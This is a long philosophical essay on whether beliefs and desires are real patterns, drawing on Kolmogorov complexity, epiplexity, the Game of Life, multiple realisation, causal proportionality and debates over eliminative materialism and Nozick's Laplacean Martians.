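Mathematicians have a standard measure of the shortest possible description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it, is

*K*(*x*) = the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts

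on some fixed universal computer. A different computer or programming language changes the value by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. The time that the program takes doesn't count, so a program of 100 bits that runs for a billion years is better than one of 101 bits that finishes at once. This suits a Laplacean, for whom time costs nothing. In the Life world, *K* for a whole history can never be much more than the bits needed for the law, the starting state and the number of generations.

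An exact description of the chess-playing configuration's starting state could take billions of bits, while a record of a game with forty moves a side takes about 400, at roughly five bits a move. Someone who wants to know only the moves, and has not seen the exact state, therefore saves bits as well as steps by thinking about chess. Most of us are in this position with other people. We know very little about the state of anyone's brain, and belief-desire psychology lets us predict a lot from the little we do know. A Laplacean already has the exact state, so the relevant measure for him is the conditional complexity *K*(*x*|*y*), the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y*. Given the law and the starting state, he needs only a program that runs the law and a key for translating streams of gliders into moves.

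We can account for running time by defining a time-bounded complexity, *K*ᵗ(*x*), as the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps. Suppose we have a thousand boards with one glider each, know where every glider starts, and want a list of where they will all be after 400 generations. A program that simply contains the answer would be about 16,000 bits long. Applying the law, even efficiently, takes 10 million updates. If we have only a million steps, we can't use the law, but the glider rule gives a very short program that finishes in time. If we have 100 million steps, we can use the law and don't need the glider rule.

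By Dennett's definition, gliders are real even for observers with unlimited time. The definition requires a description shorter than the full listing, not the shortest possible one, and the glider rule is shorter than 16,000 bits whoever uses it. The time available determines who needs the rule. A Laplacean could work out which patterns a predictor limited to any given number of steps would depend on. So gliders exist in his world too, but he doesn't need them for forecasting. The same may be true of beliefs and desires.

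Dennett's definition implies that a Laplacean might find a pattern in frame F even though no human could. The noise in the six frames came from a computer's random-number generator, so it was not truly random. As Dennett notes, the instructions for such a generator take up very little space. Anyone who knew the instructions and the generator's starting number could reproduce the noise exactly. If the instructions and the number together took fewer than 900 bits, frame F would have a pattern. Dennett treats the frame as patternless, which is sensible for us. But if a pattern can be real whether or not anyone can find its description, he cannot appeal to our inability to find this one.

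*Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function* (2015) raises a worry like Haugeland's, that the concept of a pattern is unclear and seems to be about knowledge. This is fair whenever Dennett measures a pattern's worth by the labour it saves, but not when he considers only the length of descriptions. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), Wallace applies Dennett's idea to physical theories at different scales. He argues that it supplies only part of an account of what exists, and that the rest has to come from mathematical structure.

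### Patterns that add nothing to others

In 2007, James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition that leaves out superfluous patterns. A real pattern, in their view, must support predictions about cases nobody has observed yet, and no simpler pattern may make it redundant. They measured simplicity by "logical depth", which is roughly the number of steps that the shortest program takes to run. They also counted only predictions that a "physically possible device" could make. This would exclude the Martians, since no physically possible device is Laplacean. McAllister objects that the definition relies on current physics to decide which patterns are real, although patterns are supposed to be our evidence for physics.

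Suñé and Martínez, in *Real Patterns and Indispensability* (2019), found a different flaw in Ladyman and Ross's definition. They imagine joining three random 200-megabyte strings end to end, then repeating the result once to make a 1,200-megabyte dataset. The first string is a real pattern in the dataset because it occurs twice. They then add 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise to that string. The padded string is useless to anyone who has the original, but it is just as real by Ladyman and Ross's definition, at least when it is restated in terms of program length.

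Their remedy is to call a pattern *Q* dispensable for some data *D* if there is another pattern *P* such that:

1. *K*(*D*|*P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D*|*P*), so that *Q* does not shorten the description of *D* for anyone who already has *P*.
2. *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*), so that *P* is the simpler of the two.

A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one set of data and is not dispensable for those data. This definition correctly excludes the padded string. But any string can be made real by inventing data for it, for example by writing the string out twice, so Suñé and Martínez restrict the definition to data from actual research.

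Gliders do badly by this definition. The law is much shorter than a long catalogue of gliders, eaters and the results of their collisions, and a short program could regenerate the catalogue by running the law on small arrangements of cells, however long that took. So for any data, adding the catalogue to the law saves at most the few bits needed for that program. This happens because Suñé and Martínez count bits. Counting computational steps instead, as Ladyman and Ross did, would make gliders more likely to qualify as real patterns.

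Belief-desire psychology does better, because nobody could regenerate it from the laws of physics alone. It also depends on how human beings happened to evolve. The laws together with an exact description of everyone's physical state would contain all the information in it, but that description would be vastly longer than any book of psychology and so could not make psychology dispensable. Psychology might still prove dispensable if the universe began in a very simple state and everything since has followed from the laws. A short program could then in principle generate the whole of history, and the Laplacean would need some further bits to locate us in it. Nobody knows whether the program and those bits would together be shorter than psychology.

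### How much interpretation a pattern needs

The arguments so far treat a high-level description as a compressed version of low-level facts. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse questions this. He accepts the theorem that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. But it doesn't follow that an economist's or psychologist's model is a compressed record of low-level detail, and he argues that the way data scientists work undermines that reading. One might also doubt it because of the stockbroker example, since we can't reconstruct his finger movements from "He wants 500 shares" the way we can reconstruct an original file from its compressed version.

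Millhouse proposed a different test in *Really Real Patterns*, also published in 2021. Finding a pattern in a physical system requires interpreting the system's states, and Millhouse asks how complex that interpretation has to be. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his view, the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. One of his examples is a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's points of view. They wanted to warn colleagues how easy it is to read a pattern into data.

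We interpret the chess-playing configuration with a key that matches streams of gliders to moves. The key may be intricate, but it works for every move of every game. We could also read a chess game into a random Life board by making a table that matches each state of the board to whatever move comes next. But that table would have to contain the whole game already, and each new game would need a new table.

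This test is more useful against Nozick's objection than the compression test, because the length of the shortest interpretation doesn't depend on anyone's computing power, so it is the same for a Martian as for us. If a short program could work out people's beliefs from their physical states and behaviour, those beliefs would be real for every observer, including one who never ran the program. But nobody has written such a program, and if Churchland is right about the brain, any program that could do this might be as unwieldy as the table for the random board.

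### Observers with limited time

Finzi and colleagues take the opposite course and build the observer's limits into the measure. Their observer is a program *P* that assigns a probability to every possible set of data *X* and must finish within *T* steps. The best such program is the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with the program's help. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, and they call the remaining bits the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures how much structure the observer can extract. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. In a frame with 25 per cent noise, the bar-code rule would count towards epiplexity and the 730 bits of exceptions would be entropy.

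Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would not have given the same result. Cryptographers use generators that stretch a short secret seed into a long string which, as far as anyone knows, no reasonably fast test can tell from a random one. A short, fast program prints the string, so its time-bounded complexity is low, but an observer without the seed can't predict the next digit better than chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to reasonably fast programs, such strings have almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. By this measure, frame F is noise for us, as Dennett wanted, though a Laplacean could justifiably disagree.

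Finzi and colleagues use the Game of Life as one example. An observer with enough time can apply the law again and again. One with less time has to learn what kinds of objects there are, how fast they travel and what happens when they collide. That takes a longer program, so the weaker observer finds more structure in the same data. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they tested a simpler world called rule 54, a single row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours.

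Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict what the row would look like after many steps. One type of network had to give the final row directly, while the other could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct type did better, and its epiplexity rose at first as computing power increased. The researchers think it was learning more kinds of objects and collisions. Past a certain threshold, the step-by-step type suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best description dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the simple law and was applying it.

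This is the closest anyone has come to testing Nozick's story experimentally. With enough computing power, the best predictor of rule 54 no longer seems to need the objects that weaker predictors rely on. The result is weaker evidence about people, because Finzi and colleagues describe the drop as uncommon and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in data from nature. Simulating such data from the basic laws of physics would probably take more computing power than any physically possible observer could have.

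### Agents and devices

Whether to describe something by its mechanism or by its goals can be tested numerically. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) moved a triangle around a small maze containing four coloured balloons and calculated how well each kind of description accounted for its path.

A "device" reacts to its surroundings. In the maze, its next move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it and on its last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which allows about 10¹⁴ different devices. An "agent" has one of the four balloons as its goal. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues calculated the best moves from every position and assumed that an agent usually makes one of them but sometimes errs. They averaged over all the devices to get the probability *M*ᵈ of the observed moves, and over all the goals to get *M*ᵍ. If both kinds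 of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = *M*ᵍ / (*M*ᵈ + *M*ᵍ).

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so the lower score wins.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
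| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference in scores for the path to the magenta balloon gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because the calculation for its path allowed for an occasional change of goal. Without this allowance, the agent score was 92.1 and the device description scored better. Neither description works well for the random path.

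Each score is also the length of an efficient encoding of the moves, with one unit equal to about 1.44 bits, so comparing the scores applies Dennett's compression test to two families of rules. The comparison is not quite even, because the calculation for agents uses a map of the whole maze, while a device can detect only the cell in front of it. A device that could keep track of its position might do much better on the path to the magenta balloon.

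Orseau and colleagues explain that if the devices included every possible program, with shorter programs counting as more probable and running time ignored, some would be interpreters that take a goal and compute what an agent with that goal would do. Anything describable as an agent could then also be described as a device, with a description longer by the length of the interpreter. A Laplacean who compared the two descriptions this way would find that the agent description never led by more than that fixed amount, however long he watched.

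The obvious correction is to penalize programs for their running time. But the agent description's planning is not penalized, so if device programs are penalized for theirs, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest, only as an example, doubling the penalty on complicated goals to compensate. The result can therefore depend heavily on how much computation is penalized.

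Another example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It includes a neural network that chooses good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But predicting a move from the short description requires working out which moves are good. Unlike the glider rule, which saves steps but no bits, this description saves bits but may require an enormous number of steps. A Laplacean could work out perfect play instantly, so he could make fuller use of the network's goal than any human could. He would then need extra bits only for the moves where the network falls short of perfect play.

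## Whether a perfect prediction leaves something unexplained

The Laplacean Martians can predict what people do without using beliefs and desires, even if beliefs and desires describe real patterns. But a good prediction is not always an explanation. Sailors used tide tables long before anyone could explain why tides occur. The Martians know far more than those sailors did, because they can trace every physical cause of what people do. Anyone who thinks the Martians still lack an explanation has to say what more there is to know.

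### The peg and the board

The best-known attempt comes from Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) discusses a version in which a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole. It doesn't go through the round one because each of its faces measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. One could also derive this result from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board. Putnam thought that this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it buries the few relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones. A rigid peg of the same shape and size would behave in the same way even if it were made of other molecules.

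Many different physical arrangements can make up the same state or action, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Jerry Fodor built an argument on it in *Special Sciences* (1974). People can pay one another with wampum, dollar bills or cheques. A law of economics about payments covers all of these, but stating it in physical terms would require a long list of unrelated events joined by "or". Fodor denied that such a list could appear in a law of nature, and concluded that the laws of economics or psychology could not be reduced to physics.

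The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar complaint in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone can tell that he will dial another 1, because he knows about the accident and wants help. He might have heard the crash without seeing it, or dialled with another finger. A physical account treats each as a separate case, so Pylyshyn objected that it misses the generalisation that covers them all.

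Sober distinguishes two complaints about physics. Putnam and Fodor claimed that physics cannot *explain* certain things, or explains them badly. Those who say that physics misses patterns and generalisations suggest that it cannot *describe* what the various cases have in common. Sober argues that even if physics cannot describe this, it may still explain everything that the other sciences explain. Dennett's objection that the Martians fail to see a real pattern is about description, so it doesn't yet show that they lack an explanation of anything.

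Sober also rejects Putnam's verdict on the peg. Explaining the peg's behaviour by its green colour would be wrong, because the colour has no effect. The atoms do have an effect, so listing them all does explain the behaviour, though it explains too much. Sober considers the choice between a general explanation and a detailed one a matter of taste. If he is right, the Martians lack only a convenient summary.

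### Six ways of moving the fingers

A small example shows more exactly when a detail is irrelevant. Suppose that Dennett's stockbroker can order 500 shares just by dialling a code, and that he can move his fingers in six ways, all equally common. If he places an order, the chance of a sale is 90 per cent, since occasionally nobody is selling. If he doesn't, it is 10 per cent, because a colleague may place the same order.

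| What the fingers do | Order placed? | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Right index finger dials the code | Yes | 90% |
| Left index finger dials the code | Yes | 90% |
| Thumb dials the code | Yes | 90% |
| Right index finger gets the last digit wrong | No | 10% |
| Right index finger dials with the receiver down | No | 10% |
| Fingers drum on the desk | No | 10% |

Someone who knows only that the broker moved his fingers should put the chance of a sale at 50 per cent. If she learns that he placed an order, she should raise it to 90 per cent, and then learning which finger he used should not change it. Learning the finger first helps her much less. The right index finger dials in three of the six cases and places an order in only one of those three, so the chance of a sale given that finger is about 37 per cent, and she should still raise it to 90 per cent when she learns that he placed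 an order.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls this relation conditional irrelevance. The exact movement is irrelevant to the sale, conditional on whether the broker placed an order, if

P(sale | do(order), do(*m*)) = P(sale | do(order))

for every movement *m* that places an order, and likewise for every movement that does not. The movement must also make a difference when nothing else is held fixed, which it does here, since a wrong digit can lose the sale. The word "do" means that somebody brings the condition about by intervening, instead of waiting to observe it. This matters because observation can mislead. If brokers used their thumbs mainly on days when the market was busy, thumbs would go with sales without helping to cause them.

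The philosopher Stephen Yablo had already proposed a similar idea in the 1990s. He held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. In his example, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet card. It is better to say that it pecked because the card was red than because the card was scarlet. In the precise version that Woodward quotes, a cause passes two tests:

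1. If something more general had happened without the cause, the effect would not have followed.
2. If the cause had happened without some more specific version of it, the effect would still have followed.

"He placed an order" passes both tests, allowing for the percentages. "He dialled with his right index finger" is too specific to pass the first, since there would probably still have been a sale if he had ordered with another finger. "He moved his fingers" fails the second because it is too general. If he had moved them without ordering, there would probably have been no sale.

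Yablo thought that mental states are related to brain states as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) disputes this, partly because different shades of one colour exclude each other, while the physical states behind a mental state do not. The finger example works without the comparison with colours, since it requires only that each movement settles whether the broker has placed an order, given the telephone and the exchange as they are.

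Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described the relation differently in papers from 1988 onwards. When boiling water cracks a sealed glass flask, particular molecules break the glass by striking it. The water's temperature doesn't strike the glass, but it more or less guarantees that some molecules will be moving fast enough to break it, much as a computer program guarantees certain electrical events without itself pushing any electrons. Jackson and Pettit therefore say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, and they call an explanation that cites it a program explanation. A molecule-by-molecule history leaves out the fact that the flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed. In the same way, the broker's desire for 500 shares programs for one of the first three movements in the table. Woodward's account makes the stronger claim that the desire and the order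 are causes in their own right, since changing either would change the outcome, but Jackson and Pettit do not need to claim this.

None of this yet makes the order a better explanation than the movement. Once we know the exact movement and the physical state of everything around it, we learn nothing more about the sale from being told that it was an order. Sober calls this the causal completeness of physics:

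P(later events | physical facts and higher-level facts) = P(later events | physical facts).

In the table, then, each description makes the other unnecessary. Woodward accepts this and argues only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the detailed one, and that people are justified in using it.

### When the exact movement still matters

Woodward points out that conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than multiple realisation. Suppose dialling with the thumb is so slow that the price has sometimes moved by the time the order arrives, and the chance of a sale after a thumb-dialled order falls to 60 per cent. There are still three ways of placing an order, so multiple realisation still holds, but the chance of a sale now depends on which one the broker uses.

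Sober gives the general formula. The probability attached to a higher-level description is an average over the physical ways of satisfying it, weighted by how common they are:

P(sale | order) = Σ P(sale | *m*) × P(*m* | order).

If the three ways are equally common, this is (90 + 90 + 60)/3, or 80 per cent. If thumbs dial four-fifths of all orders, it drops to 66 per cent, although nothing about any finger or the exchange has changed. In Sober's own example, cigarettes might contain either of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other, and the two might tend to cause different tumours that need different treatments. A doctor who knew only that her patient smoked would lack important information about the patient's risk and likely treatment.

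Dennett said that any way the stockbroker ordered the shares would produce "just about the same effect". This is an empirical claim, and it may be less true of beliefs and desires than of orders. Suppose two brokers want the same shares and believe the same things about the market, but one hasn't slept for two days and so is more likely to misdial. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain matter to many psychological phenomena even when one knows all the psychological facts, and that an explanation using both kinds of fact is then better than a purely psychological one. *Autonomy generalised* develops his account to allow for cases in which the higher-level facts make only some of the physical details irrelevant.

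Some cases in physics come closer to the ideal. Given a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, almost any arrangement of its molecules leads to the same large-scale behaviour. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who remark that otherwise anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks.

### What the Martians can work out

All these facts about irrelevance are facts about what would happen if the broker moved differently, and the Martians can calculate those as easily as the actual future. By running the laws forward for all six movements and for the many states in which the market might be, they can fill in the whole table. (Each run has a definite result, so the percentages are the shares of market states in which a sale follows.)

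The strongest objection to the claim that the Martians are missing an explanation is that fundamental physics can in principle answer every question about what would have happened under other physically possible conditions. The philosopher Brad Weslake made this argument, and the people best placed to resist it largely accept it. Woodward agrees that no information of this kind is missing. He also allows that a complete list of colours, marked to show whether the pigeon pecks at each, captures what its pecking depends on as fully as the word "red" does. The list is only longer, which would not matter to a Laplacean.

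Woodward does insist that somebody has to produce an explanation, not just be able to derive it. Richard Feynman remarked in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs electrons, from which the phenomenon presumably follows. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on. Martians who have computed only the actual future are somewhat like Feynman. They know that the broker's finger will move and that the sale will follow, but they have not worked out which features of the movement mattered. So a perfect forecast can leave something unexplained. Unlike Feynman, though, the Martians can carry out the derivation effortlessly whenever the question occurs to them.

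A computer can also group the movements automatically. Researchers in machine learning have developed a method called causal feature learning, which builds higher-level variables out of detailed data. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* argues that Yablo's idea is implicit in this method. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives a rule of this kind and illustrates it with a simulated population of neurons that responds to bars. Under the rule, two detailed states belong in the same group exactly when producing either one would give the effect the same probability. Applied to the table, the rule would put the first three movements in one group and the last three in another, without anyone having to tell the computer what an order is.

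### Dispensed with or rediscovered

Suppose the Martians do this and call the first group G. They may then be able to do without the concept of an order, or G may be that concept under another name.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if physical states fix the higher-level ones, a higher-level explanation may have nothing left to contribute. Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, replies that a higher-level explanation becomes redundant only if a lower-level account can replace it without loss. The replacement must answer the same question over the same range of conditions and at the same level of detail, and one must be able to specify it independently of the result to be explained. It need not use the higher-level explanation's vocabulary.

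Zhang illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. People choose between two answers while doing a second task that is either light or demanding, and slow wrong answers are more common when it is demanding. In one neural model, a signal that gets through produces a fast, correct answer, and a signal that fails leads to a slow guess, which is wrong half the time. For easy stimuli, the signal gets through 80 per cent of the time when the second task is light and 60 per cent when it is demanding, so slow errors rise from 10 to 20 per cent. For hard stimuli, the signal gets through 60 and 40 per cent of the time, so slow errors rise from 20 to 30 per cent. If there is independent evidence for these probabilities, this model replaces the psychological explanation without loss. A second model produces the same total numbers of errors and fast answers as the first, but all its errors are fast,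 so it fails to explain why slow errors become more common.

Group G has trouble meeting the independence requirement. If G is just "the movements that tend to lead to a sale", then explaining the sale by G is like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it is one of the pills that make people sleepy. The Martians can find a better explanation by looking at what happens between the movement and the sale. All three movements in G send the same sequence of pulses down the line, and none of the other movements does. "He sent that sequence" explains the sale well without mentioning orders or anyone's wishes.

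But it explains less than "He placed an order" does. A client who places an order also becomes liable to pay, can cancel it, and is entitled to complain if the clerk ignores it. A crossed wire that happened to produce the same pulses might lead to the same sale and have none of these consequences once people found out. Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016) raises a related difficulty for Woodward. If the best cause is whatever covers every way of producing the effect, we should say that the pigeon pecked because someone showed it a red card or tickled its chin or stimulated its brain, which is nearly vacuous. Woodward answers that these are separate causes and belong in separate variables, because an experimenter can change one without changing the others, and a blindfold would block only the card. The Martians could use the same reasoning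 to separate orders from crossed wires.

But the Martians could not group movements by all their effects, because each finger disturbs the air differently and every group would contain only one movement. They must choose which effects to consider. If they choose sales, they are already using a higher-level notion, since a sale may take the form of ink on paper or magnetised spots on a disk. Woodward accepts that every explanation is relative to a choice of what to explain. The laws of physics do not determine this choice, and someone interested in air currents could sort the broker's movements differently without being wrong.

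Suppose they choose to ask about payments, complaints and cancellations as well as sales, and refine their groups until one fits all these connections. They would then have rediscovered the concept of an order, and would seem to lack only the word. They would not need the concept for forecasting, but they would be using it to say what the sale depended on. If they stop at the pulses, they do without the concept but also give up the wider generalisation that Pylyshyn cared about.

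### Whether the physical variants have anything in common

A broker can also order shares by speaking, writing a letter or nodding across a trading floor. These orders share no sequence of pulses, and it is not obvious that they share any physical feature that other noises, marks and nods lack. A defender of Dennett may say that nobody could group them together without understanding what the broker means.

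John McDowell made a claim of this form about values in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). An outsider who did not understand what a community admired in the actions it called kind might study a long list of them, described without any evaluation, and still have no idea how to continue it. McDowell suggested that there may be no way to group just these actions using non-evaluative descriptions. Philosophers have since called a concept shapeless if its instances can't be grouped that way.

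Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith answered in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn such words from a finite number of examples and then mostly agree on how to apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common at the lower level, learners would have had nothing to learn from them, and their agreement about new cases would be inexplicable.

McDowell's side can reply that learners pick up the kindness itself, or in the broker's case what he means, and not some physical feature that goes with it. But what reaches a learner from outside is light, sound and other physical influences, and a finite brain turns these into a verdict. Some physical rule must therefore separate the cases she accepts from those she rejects, even if it is as complicated as her brain.­

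The Martians could find this rule by simulating a competent clerk and recording which noises, marks and nods she would accept as orders. This purely physical procedure would sort new cases as well as she does, but only because her understanding of brokers is built into the simulation. The clerk can be wrong, for instance when a broker is joking, so the Martians would also have to simulate the colleagues and courts that correct her.

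The claim of shapelessness therefore holds only in a weaker form. The variants share a physical description, but perhaps nobody would single it out unless they were already following what people mean, directly or through a simulated clerk. Dennett made a stronger claim when he wrote that the patterns are describable only from the intentional stance.

### Kim's and Sober's doubts

If the variants of an order really had nothing physical in common, that would both help and hurt the case for higher-level explanation. Kim argued in 1992 that multiple realisation threatens the very laws it was supposed to protect. Jade, for example, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who tests a thousand pieces of jade and finds them all green may have tested only jadeite, and would then have no reason to expect nephrite to be green. Kim asked why, if pain or belief is a similar mixture of unrelated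 physical states, anything we learn from some cases should hold for the rest.

Orders sent by letter and by telephone have the same effect because exchanges train their clerks to treat them alike. Nothing comparable makes jadeite and nephrite behave alike. Learning and natural selection may work on brains somewhat as training works on clerks, since people who want water all have to end up drinking it, however their brains are wired. But this explains why the generalisation holds by describing how the physical differences came not to matter, and the Martians could trace that history physically.

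Kim also held that reduction can be local. Even if pain in general has no single physical basis, pain in human beings might have one, and neuroscience could then explain human pain. Sober replies that it is legitimate to ask about both human pain and pain in general, and that explaining the first would not settle the question about the second. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists several recent critics who question whether multiple realisation is as widespread as philosophers assumed. Their doubts concern how psychological states relate to the brain, and do not extend to whether people can dial with different fingers.

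Haug argues in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that the debate puts too much weight on multiple realisation. The things that have a hue are exactly the things that have a colour, but mentioning only something's hue leaves out its brightness and saturation. So an explanation can omit irrelevant detail without applying to any more cases. Putnam's explanation of the peg mentions only shape, size and rigidity, and Haug thinks it would be better than the atomic one even if pegs could be made of only one material. He adds that people can confirm that such pegs don't fit such holes without knowing anything about atoms. But the Martians already know about the atoms, so this gives them no reason to prefer the shorter explanation.

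Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Sober argues that it is a mistake to discard a belief, once accepted, because it is no longer needed to explain anything. "The broker placed an order" and "His finger moved in this way" are not rivals, and the same evidence can support both. If the Martians have good evidence that the broker placed an order, being able to explain the sale without mentioning the order gives them no reason to deny that he placed it.

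## Whether the predictor can do without beliefs and desires in its own case

Nozick's Martians can predict human beings without ascribing beliefs or desires to them, but they also have to think about themselves and one another. Dennett's prediction contest is flawed because the Martian in it already treats his opponent as a believer. Dennett generalised from this flaw, arguing that an intelligent being can take the physical stance towards anyone, "oneself included", but must also take the intentional stance towards itself, and towards its fellows if it wants to learn what they know. If the Martians observe, theorise, predict and communicate, he wrote, "they view themselves as intentional systems".

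Dennett claims that the Martians have the concepts of belief and desire and apply them to themselves, but he grants that they might fail to recognise human beings as believers. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't show that anyone needs the concepts of belief and desire to predict people.

### Observing, theorising and deciding

Theorists must be able to find out that they were wrong. If a Martian calculates that a car will arrive at six and then sees it arrive at five past, he must distinguish what the car did from what he expected it to do. He therefore needs expectations that can turn out wrong, and these are much like beliefs.

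But a tide-predicting program also compares its forecasts with gauge readings and adjusts itself when they differ. It stores a forecast and an error without classifying either as a belief. Young children who fail the Sally–Anne test observe things, expect things and talk, although they have trouble understanding that someone else's belief is false. So people can have beliefs without thinking of themselves as having them, and Dennett needs more than the Martians' observation and prediction to show that they view themselves as believers.

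Dennett has a better argument from communication. In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), he observed that we expect to communicate with people because we presume that they are rational. When someone reacts strangely to a remark, we first suppose that he didn't hear it or doesn't know English, and only later question his rationality. Martians who argued about their forecasts would presumably treat one another the same way.

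The English philosopher Stuart Hampshire, whom Dennett credits with the point about learning what others know, also wrote about what is special in one's own case. In *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), he and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between being certain what one will do because one has decided and being certain because of the evidence. A smoker may have excellent evidence that he will light a cigarette after dinner, but the evidence doesn't answer the question of whether to light it. If he lets it settle the matter, he treats the cigarette as something that will happen to him. A Martian who had calculated his own next movement would be in the same position as long as he still had to make up his mind.

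This supports Dennett better than the argument from theorising does, because it applies to anyone who has to choose. But people making a choice mostly think about the world, not about their own minds. A driver who decides to take another road thinks "the bridge is down". He needs the thought "I believe that the bridge is down" only when he wonders whether he might be mistaken, or has to explain himself to somebody who knows that the bridge is open.

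If the Martians regard one another as believers, consistency gives them a reason to regard us as believers too. They can predict human beings from physics, but Martian bodies obey physics too. So a Martian who counts his neighbour as a believer cannot deny that Mrs Gardner is one merely because physical laws govern her movements. He would have to find some other difference between her and his neighbour. But he doesn't have to consider the question, and his predictions will be just as good if he never does.

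### Cognitive suicide

A bolder Martian might deny that anyone has beliefs, himself included. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can coherently say this. Norman Malcolm, in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), gave an early version of the argument:

1. If neurophysiology completely explains our movements, nobody ever acts on an intention.
2. To assert something, one must utter a sentence intentionally.
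3. Anyone who asserts that neurophysiology completely explains our movements is therefore a counterexample to his own assertion.

Malcolm thought the theory was consistent, since the universe might have contained only organisms of which it was true. He thought the absurdity lay in asserting it. If I say that I am unconscious, my saying so proves me wrong, but someone else can say it of me truly. Nobody could assert the theory without refuting it. Speakers could avoid this only by exempting themselves from the theory, which Malcolm called a form of solipsism. The Martians come close to this position if they explain us by physics and themselves by their reasons.

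The Martians face a difficulty only if a complete physical explanation rules out one in terms of intentions. Malcolm admitted in a postscript that he had not really proved this, and Dennett's 1973 paper tries to show that it is false. Without that premise, the Martians can predict everything from physics, never using the concept of belief, and still leave open whether anyone has beliefs.

Eliminative materialists claim that there are no beliefs. Lynne Rudder Baker called the result "cognitive suicide", the title of her 1988 essay. Her charge is that someone who gives up belief also gives up what she needs to accept, assert or argue for anything, including the claim that there are no beliefs. *Saving Belief* (Baker 1987) argues that concepts such as belief cannot be reduced to concepts of other kinds, and that our cognitive enterprises cannot do without them.

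Churchland considers a version of the objection based on meaning. His critic says that the statement of eliminative materialism is meaningless unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If the statement is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so it is meaningless and therefore cannot be true. Churchland replies that this argument has an extra premise, a theory of meaning that takes beliefs for granted. The absurd conclusion shows that some premise must be rejected, but it could just as well be that theory as eliminative materialism.

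He illustrates the reply with a parallel from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a substance called vital spirit distinguished living things from dead ones. A vitalist of the time could have told someone who denied that vital spirit existed that the denial refuted itself, because a man without vital spirit would be dead, and a dead man's noises mean nothing. This argument assumed that only vital spirit could make anything alive, though it would have seemed instantly plausible at the time.

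Churchland is right that Baker's charge begs the question if it is meant as a refutation. It assumes that nobody can assert anything without believing it, which is part of what eliminative materialists reject. John Turri describes an eliminativist named Ellie who says, "It is raining but I do not believe that it is raining." This would be absurd from most people, but Turri finds it perfectly reasonable from her, as John N. Williams reports in *Eliminativism, Dialetheism and Moore's Paradox* (2013). Taylor also rejects the arguments that eliminative materialism is incoherent, in *How not to refute eliminative materialism* (1994).

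The parallel with vitalism helps Churchland less than it seems to. People who argued about vital spirit could still tell the living from the dead by breath, warmth and growth, and biology eventually explained these signs without vital spirit. An eliminative materialist needs a comparable account of the difference between asserting a sentence and merely making a noise, or between persuading someone with evidence and with a drug. Churchland only sketches possibilities. In one, the sentences a speaker would confidently assent to are one-dimensional projections of "solids" in a four- or five-dimensional space of brain states. In another, people replace language with a system whose strings, called "übersatzen", are neither true nor false.

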